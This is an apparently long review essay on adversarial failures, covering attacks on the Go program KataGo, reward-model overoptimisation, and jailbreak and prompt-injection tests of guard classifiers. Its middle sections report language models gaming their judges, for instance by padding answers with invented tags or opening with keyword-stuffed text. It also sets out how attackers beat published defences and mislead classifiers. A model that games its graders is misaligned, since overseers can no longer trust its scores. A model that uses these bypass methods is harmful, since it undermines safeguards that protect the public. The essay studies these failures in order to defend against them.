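Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern that predicts labels but that people can't see may be an artefact, a third possibility besides a real property of the objects and random noise. Artefacts come from the way someone records or processes a scene. Lens flare in a photograph, for instance, reliably indicates where a bright light is, but nobody standing in the scene would find the flare. An artefact can therefore be useful for prediction, unlike noise.

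Buckner connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colors after t. Goodman asked why we should trust the first rule and not the second, and found no answer except that "green" is well established in our practice.

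W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike. On his account, we find green things similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the similarities we see, but no reason to think the ones we miss are unreliable. A network did not evolve our sense of similarity, so among the many rules that fit its training photographs, it may learn one that no person would consider, and that rule may still work on new photographs.

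Some patterns that people can't see are real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks drab to us may look vivid to them. Buckner speculates that such patterns helped AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins better than earlier methods. To tell them from artefacts, he suggests working out which design choices produce them, checking whether very different methods find the same ones, and testing whether changing the pattern changes anything else. For example, he used to get migraines with visual disturbances on sunny rides through a particular German forest. The disturbances perfectly predicted where he was, but treating them would not have changed the forest.

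The evidence is mixed. The fixed-rule experiment suggests that most of what standard attacks exploit is not noise, although Nakkiran's examples behave much like noise. Networks of different designs find the same patterns, which suggests that the patterns are not just artefacts of one design, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they may be artefacts of learning from labels. Buckner argues that the same pattern can be an artefact when a network is used for one purpose and useful information when it is used for another.

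The Potemkin village argument is that classifiers with good test results have not learned the underlying concepts. The argument is strongest if the pattern is noise, because the network then changes its answer for a reason that has nothing to do with pandas or gibbons. Even then, the fault may be fixable, as it was with Nakkiran's black and white images when training stopped early.

If the pattern is an artefact, the network has learned a reliable sign of pandas but not what makes something a panda. Someone who picks out sunny photographs by their lens flare will usually be right until the photographer buys a better lens. High accuracy on a test set made the same way as the training set would not show which of the two the network had learned.

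The argument is weakest if the pattern is a real property of the animals. It assumes that anyone who had the concept would keep the same answer after a tiny alteration, but a creature that could see the pattern might have good reason to hesitate. The network would then be detecting a real feature of gibbons that people can't see. It would still be wrong about the altered photograph, which shows a panda with some of a gibbon's pattern added by a computer. On Buckner's reading of Zhou and Firestone, networks may be fairly good at judging what an image looks like, but lack the means to distinguish that from what it is.

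## Failures found by trained opponents and by training itself, 2022 to 2026

When a network mislabels a slightly altered photograph, the mistake is hard to interpret because the network may be responding to a real pattern that people can't see. Mistakes in the board game Go are easier to interpret because both players see every stone and the rules decide who wins. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it.

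In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations refines both. The program learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of this method provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so KataGo should have been an unusually hard target.

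### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the weights. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then ones that searched more.

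The first adversary exploited a technicality by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

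They repeated the training against the patched program, this time using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new adversary did not need the passing trick:

| Version of KataGo | Search per move, in positions visited | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 100% of 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

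With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner.

### A trap that beginners can see

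In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Starting at move 20, the adversary placed a small cluster of stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the cluster with a connected ring of stones, which the adversary then slowly enclosed. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that the researchers thought a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

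Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself caused the error by comparing positions that differed by one or two stones. Changing the colour of a single stone could break the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trap from the game records and won 14 of 15 games on a public server against its strongest program, which was based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

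KataGo's failures support the Potemkin village argument better than altered photographs do. A human player and KataGo both have complete information about the board, so a difference in perception can't explain why they evaluate a ring of stones differently. The rules determine whether a group survives, and KataGo fails at what it was trained to do, which is to win. People can also describe the trap, learn it and use it against several programs, so the error doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of stones.

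A KataGo developer gives a more ordinary explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Rings are so rare in KataGo's self-play games that it has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over enough. This explanation is probably correct, but the rule of capture is the same for a ring as for any other group, and novices need only a short explanation to avoid the trap. KataGo's network seems to have learned how common shapes usually fare, but not a general way to tell whether a group will survive.

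More search closes part of this gap. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move after 1,600 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had begun a form of adversarial training in December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But an adversary trained further against the new KataGo won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, 27% at 65,536. The developers added positions from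 this attack to the practice games. The researchers trained another adversary, which used a bigger ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

They also found an attack that does not use rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that is usually harmless, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions were the same under every version of the repetition rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which almost never matters.

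In another defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

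Tseng and colleagues also tried a different network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that it might have learned a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to roughly the level of top human players. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games using rings. Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a combined network evaluated the ring positions in 24 recorded games considerably more accurately than a convolutional network.

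Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. But most of the attacks that beat their defences were new versions of the same trap that a human player would find only slightly different.

### When training searches for a judge's errors

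The researchers in the Go studies set out to find KataGo's errors, but training one model on another's scores can find the scoring model's errors even when nobody is looking for them. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training reinforces any answer with a high score, including bad answers that the reward model overrates.

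Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimising against a learned reward model harms answer quality. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

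They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score R, which starts at 0, closely follows

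best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality first improves, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero shows where true quality peaks:

best-of-n: d = α / (2β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises the chosen answer's proxy score but lowers its gold score to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues worked out their best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

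For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top one by proxy score described a tornado as a swirling cloud of air, and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single questions do not follow the formula neatly. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

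Random error in the proxy could not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises true quality by a fraction

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of the rise in the proxy score. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They considered their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so none of this requires intent.

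Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But the gold model is also a learned judge, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

### Graders that models exploited in 2026

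Developers now often use a language model to judge another model's answers during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics with scores from a small language model that could see the correct answers. The scores rose sharply, but the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had begun to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

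A person would notice such answers at once, but other exploits are less obvious. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the answers that fooled judges of mathematics were ordinary wrong solutions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote another model's instructions to raise that model's scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program had the model open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge's developers had tuned it on 15 sets of files until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on all 54 sets it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

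Training does not find every loophole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. In one run, the model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, whereas a human attacker can try something the model would never write.

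### Stopping early and retraining the judge

If true quality rises before it falls, developers could stop optimising at the peak. Gao and colleagues tested a common way of limiting optimisation, a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. In the mathematics experiment, a KL penalty prevented most of the exploitation. A penalty on steep gradients during training also prevented most of it, and gave better final accuracy.

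The judge's score keeps rising after quality peaks, though, so developers need a separate measure of quality, such as an answer key or new human ratings, to know when to stop. This is feasible for school mathematics, but harder for long answers whose mistakes people often miss.

Better training data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement is at most

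σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the model can do no better than to pick the best relevant answer among them. If p is 1%, for example, 100,000 comparisons support a K of about 7.6. Doubling that K takes about 200 million comparisons, and raises the greatest possible improvement by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape fitted the results closely.

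Developers can also collect new comparisons as the answers change, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning that covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each:

R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each doubling of the number of stages should add βd log 2 to true quality. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

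Fixing one exploit can also lead to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when its critiques of answers matched human ones. At first the reward depended on how many of the human points the model covered, so it wrote far too many critiques. The researchers changed the measure, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critiques, which raised its critique reward while its reward for correct verdicts fell. They then added a check for repetition to the grader's instructions.

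Other remedies make the judge harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models can substantially reduce over-optimisation, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the quirks of individual judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a grader's written criteria before training starts, and describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the model is not always optimising for the same list.

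The Go results are a warning against relying on retraining alone, since nine rounds did not produce a program that withstood the next adversary. But in Go the adversary could always adapt to the finished program. Developers who train a language model control the search for high scores, so they can stop it, inspect the answers and correct the judge before releasing anything. They lose this advantage when outsiders can send inputs to a finished judge, as they can with the classifiers that guard language models.

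## Classifiers that guard language models, 2022 to 2026

A guard classifier screens what goes into or comes out of a language model and blocks whatever it labels harmful. Accuracy on ordinary traffic is almost useless for judging a guard, because very few people ask for dangerous help. Suppose 20 out of a million requests are for instructions on making a weapon. A guard that blocks nothing labels 99.998% of the requests correctly, so it is more accurate than a guard that catches all 20 but also refuses 0.38% of the harmless requests, or about 3,800.

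The few people who want dangerous help also keep trying. They lose little when they are refused, and they can reword the request until a version gets through, as spam senders did. Developers therefore need to know how hard it is to find a failure deliberately.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied this problem on a task where mistakes would be harmless. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block it if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers treated every missed injury as a catastrophe. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

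"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" (2022) describes a classifier trained to detect injuries in stories. It was first trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then went through three rounds of adversarial training. These used descriptions of injuries that contractors had written to get past the classifier, automatic paraphrases of those descriptions, and further examples that contractors wrote with the help of a software tool. Contractors could write whatever they liked, whereas most adversarial training of image classifiers allows only small changes to an image.

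The finished filter blocked any sentence if the classifier put the probability of injury above about 0.2%, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage because the language model could propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A chatbot's guard can't be nearly as strict, because a user usually can't replace a refused question with a different one.

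Of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed 2 of these before adversarial training and 2 afterwards. But the training increased the average time contractors took to construct a failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 minutes to 26 with it.

Random sampling could not have shown such a difference. Two misses in 100,000 snippets are compatible with a true average of 0.2 to 7, by the standard calculation for rare events. The researchers would have needed about 2.4 million labelled snippets per classifier to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an average of 2 misses per 100,000 from an average of 1.

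It is doubtful that the classifier had become much more robust. Redwood Research, which ran the study, later expressed regret in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* about the optimistic tone of its first announcement. The original aim was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. But one researcher constructed a gruesome and unmistakable injury in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% probability of being an injury. Redwood Research suspects that the classifier had largely learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, most of which were borderline cases. The increase in attack time from 13 to 26 minutes would probably not deter an attacker in any case.

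Some of the misses may also be weak evidence about adversarial training, because the classifier was small and could miss an injury just by misinterpreting the scene. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, though Ziegler and colleagues expected even the best models of 2022 to make some.

### Which failures count

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied guard classifiers to a more serious problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through "jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a language model that get past its safeguards.

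The researchers were mainly concerned about a non-expert who needs help with many steps of a complicated process and can't check whether the answers are right. Such a person needs detailed and reliable answers to nearly all of their questions, so the researchers did not count every harmful answer as a failure and concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a domain. This standard is less strict than the true worst case, under which a single mistake counts as total failure, but it is closer to the harm the guard is meant to prevent. It would be the wrong standard if a single answer could cause that harm.

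Developers of these guards begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes training examples of both kinds, and other programs translate, paraphrase or disguise them with known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

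Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though they obtained some harmful information. One report at first seemed to show a success, but the cause was an error in the software around the classifiers.

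The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with attacks held out from training, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the guard. The 3,000 hours of attacks targeted the prototype, not the version with the 0.38-point increase, so the paper does not show that one guard achieved both results.

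An attacker can also get past a 95% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 tries. Getting answers to ten different questions this way would take about 200 tries on average, which might lead the company to close the account. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could ask each question once.

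Goodfellow's rule for weighing natural accuracy against accuracy under attack roughly indicates when such a guard is worthwhile. If one request in a million is an attack, a guard that refuses an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and stops an extra 81% of attacks is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 4,700 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If the guard refuses only an extra 0.05% of harmless requests, the ratio falls to about 620. Either ratio is easy to accept when the guard blocks help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, but not when it blocks rude language.

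### Failures per attempt and hours per failure

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that replaces the guard's separate checks of the prompt and the answer. It reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. This design cost about 50% more to run because a larger classifier now had to read the answers.

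Later versions used less compute by having a lightweight classifier decide which conversations needed further checking. In the final system, this first classifier is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Attackers again tried to get answers to forbidden questions, this time eight. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one method got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

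| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

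The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Anthropic's later version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the new designs. The new designs' savings in computation are much clearer.

Accuracy depends on the mix of inputs in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mix. Failures per query and hours per failure measure how much work an attacker has to do. More attempts usually turn up more failures, so counting failures per query makes tests of different lengths comparable. Hours are easier to convert into money and staff. Attackers put an estimated 1,736 hours into the final system, and the one serious failure took its finder 30 hours.

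However, these counts are small. If the older design and the exchange classifier were equally robust, their 15 failures would still split at least this favourably for the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The same calculation comparing the final system with the older design gives about 15%. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but they may not be, because one participant can report several variants of the same idea.

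The number of queries also depends on the attackers' habits. Someone who sends thousands of hopeless variants lowers the failure rate without making the guard stronger. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants whose queries the guard refused 5% of the time or less, because they might not have been attacking it. The organisers also changed the contest for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000.

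Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours sets only a loose limit on how often attackers could find one. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per 580 hours. Ten people working full time would work 580 hours in about a week and a half.

A more skilled attacker may need less time to find a failure. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours per failure therefore depends on who the attackers are and which tools they use.

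Other testers also measure safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

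*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. An attacker who can choose among these models will choose a cheap one, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only to the extent that weaker models can't give the same help.

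All these figures measure the effort needed to find a failure for the first time. Once somebody publishes a working method, others can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it, just as a spammer can send everybody the one message that got through. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. That helps against people who copy the technique, but it doesn't show how long a new one would take to find.

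### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

High success rates against known attacks have misled developers before, notably with the image defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. They defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested in more than 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

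Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop "prompt injections", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The defence MetaSecAlign had allowed 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections to succeed, but an automated search designed to beat it succeeded 96% of the time. Against MELON, another defence, a search given no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one given information about how it worked succeeded 95%.

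Four of the 12 were guard classifiers. The automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search used each guard's confidence score after every attempt, which makes finding a successful attack much easier than when the only feedback is a refusal. The researchers also ran a contest in which over 500 participants had less feedback but still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the guards.

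Overall, people were better than programs at finding failures. On a selected subset of tests, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. With image classifiers, however, a simple program that follows the gradient finds failures far more reliably than a person can. Text is harder to search automatically because it changes in whole words, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model. A guard that withstands today's automated attacks may therefore still fail against a patient person.

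Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also warn that attacks can fool the language models researchers use to judge whether an answer is harmful, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Anthropic's contests relied on language models to grade answers, so their failure counts could contain such errors.

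These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the 12 defences did not include its classifiers. Three of the four guards that Nasr and colleagues defeated were built on BERT, a much smaller kind of language model than the ones Anthropic used. The attackers also had an easier goal, since each attack on those guards had to succeed at only one task, while a serious failure in Anthropic's contests required detailed answers to at least six questions. Anthropic's figures deserve more trust than most, and far more than a low success rate on a list of old attacks, because people with a financial incentive spent many hours attacking the actual system.

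Researchers still test defences against existing attacks. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new defence with earlier ones and with three guard models, using five existing attack methods with 50 to 104 prompts each. The new defence did best or nearly best on all six language models. The comparison is fair for those five methods, but attackers who know about the new defence would try others.

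### An attempt at proof

Certificates for image classifiers cover every change up to a stated distance. Text has no equally useful measure of distance, because one changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it with entirely different words. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for guarantees inside the classifier.

Just before its final step, a guard of the kind they studied has turned the text into a long list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The final step adds them up with weights w_i and a constant b, then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a higher score. The researchers collected these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, so that each number lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. The smallest sum anywhere in the box is

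z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

If even this sum gives a score above the blocking threshold, the guard provably blocks every list in the box.

For example, suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, b is 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If the first number is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 1, the smallest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The lowest score is then 0.73, which is above the threshold, so the whole box is certified. If the second number can be as high as 3, the smallest sum is −1, the lowest score is 0.27, and the proof fails.

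The proof failed for all three guards that Kezins and colleagues had trained. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the guards already missed them, and no box containing such a text can pass. The failure is less informative than it sounds because an ordinary test on the same texts would have revealed these misses.

Their second method fits a smooth probability distribution to the toxic texts and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. They tried a balanced threshold and a cautious one, set low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a small test:

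| Guard built from | Test accuracy, balanced threshold | Share of distribution blocked, balanced threshold | Share blocked, cautious threshold | Harmless texts blocked out of 100, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90% | 55% | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 80% | 80% | 3 |

The least accurate guard had the best coverage at the balanced threshold. The guard built from Llama was the most accurate but the hardest to describe with a box, because its lists for toxic texts were widely scattered. A single box drawn around known toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones. At the cautious threshold, BERT had perfect coverage but blocked more than half of the harmless texts.

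These percentages are still averages over texts like those in the collection, and an attacker would look for texts the guard doesn't block. The method also covers only the guard's last step. It doesn't show which lists of numbers a real text could produce, and it guarantees nothing about kinds of harm missing from the collection.

### Making a guard block harmless requests

A guard can also fail by refusing harmless requests. Lee and colleagues asked one language model 500 ordinary exam questions. It refused 1 question with no added defence, 372 with one earlier defence and 393 with another. Neither defence was a guard classifier, but the result shows why a low success rate for attackers means little unless developers also report refusals of harmless requests.

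An attacker can cause such refusals on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is about guards that check pictures as well as text. The researchers altered harmless pictures so slightly that people would not notice, and four guard models then blocked between 78% and 84% of legitimate requests that included the altered pictures. The attack worked even though the researchers did not know what the simulated users would ask about the pictures.

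In Barreno and colleagues' older terminology, this is an availability attack, like the dictionary spam that made SpamBayes block legitimate mail. Someone who wanted to damage a competitor's service could post altered pictures online and wait for people to use them. The guard would then refuse those users' innocent requests as violent or sexual, and they might stop trusting it or turn it off.

Such an attacker has reason to keep the changes small, because people are less likely to share a picture that looks tampered with. Gilmer and colleagues had found no real system whose attackers must start from a given image and keep their changes unnoticeable. This case comes close, although the attacker can choose the starting picture. The attack requires full access to the guard's internals. Outsiders have that access to guard models that developers publish, but usually not to a company's private one.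 Shi and colleagues tested the attack only on simulated users.

The two kinds of attack make it harder to choose a threshold. If developers lower the score at which a guard blocks a request, attackers have to work harder to get a harmful request through, but a smaller change is enough to make the guard block a harmless one. A company that tests its guard only with jailbreaks will see the benefit of a lower threshold but not this drawback.

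## Measuring how a classifier's concepts differ from human ones, 2022 to 2026

A company that runs a guard classifier mainly needs to know how much work it takes to fool it, but researchers who use failures to study what a classifier has learned need to measure how its concepts differ from human ones. According to the Potemkin village argument of 2014, classifiers with good test results lack the concepts behind their labels, but the argument included no way to measure how far a network's concept of a cat is from a person's. Later researchers have looked for this difference in how networks store features, in the range of images they accept, and in the mistakes they make about concepts they can define.

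### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. On a common view, a layer represents a feature such as "has fur" as a direction in the space of possible lists, and the distance along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, reads the scores of 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so some of the directions it uses must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely interfere with one another.

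The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer measures feature 1 by projecting h onto v₁, which gives

v₁·h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, and doing so here recovers all three strengths exactly.

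Suppose the network classifies feature 1 as present whenever its reading is above 0.5, and an attacker can change each feature's strength by up to 0.3. The attacker lowers a₁ to 0.7 and raises the other two strengths from 0 to 0.3. The reading falls to 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.4, so the network classifies feature 1 as absent even though its true strength is still well above the threshold. In a layer with three dimensions and no overlap, the reading would be 0.7 and the attack would fail.

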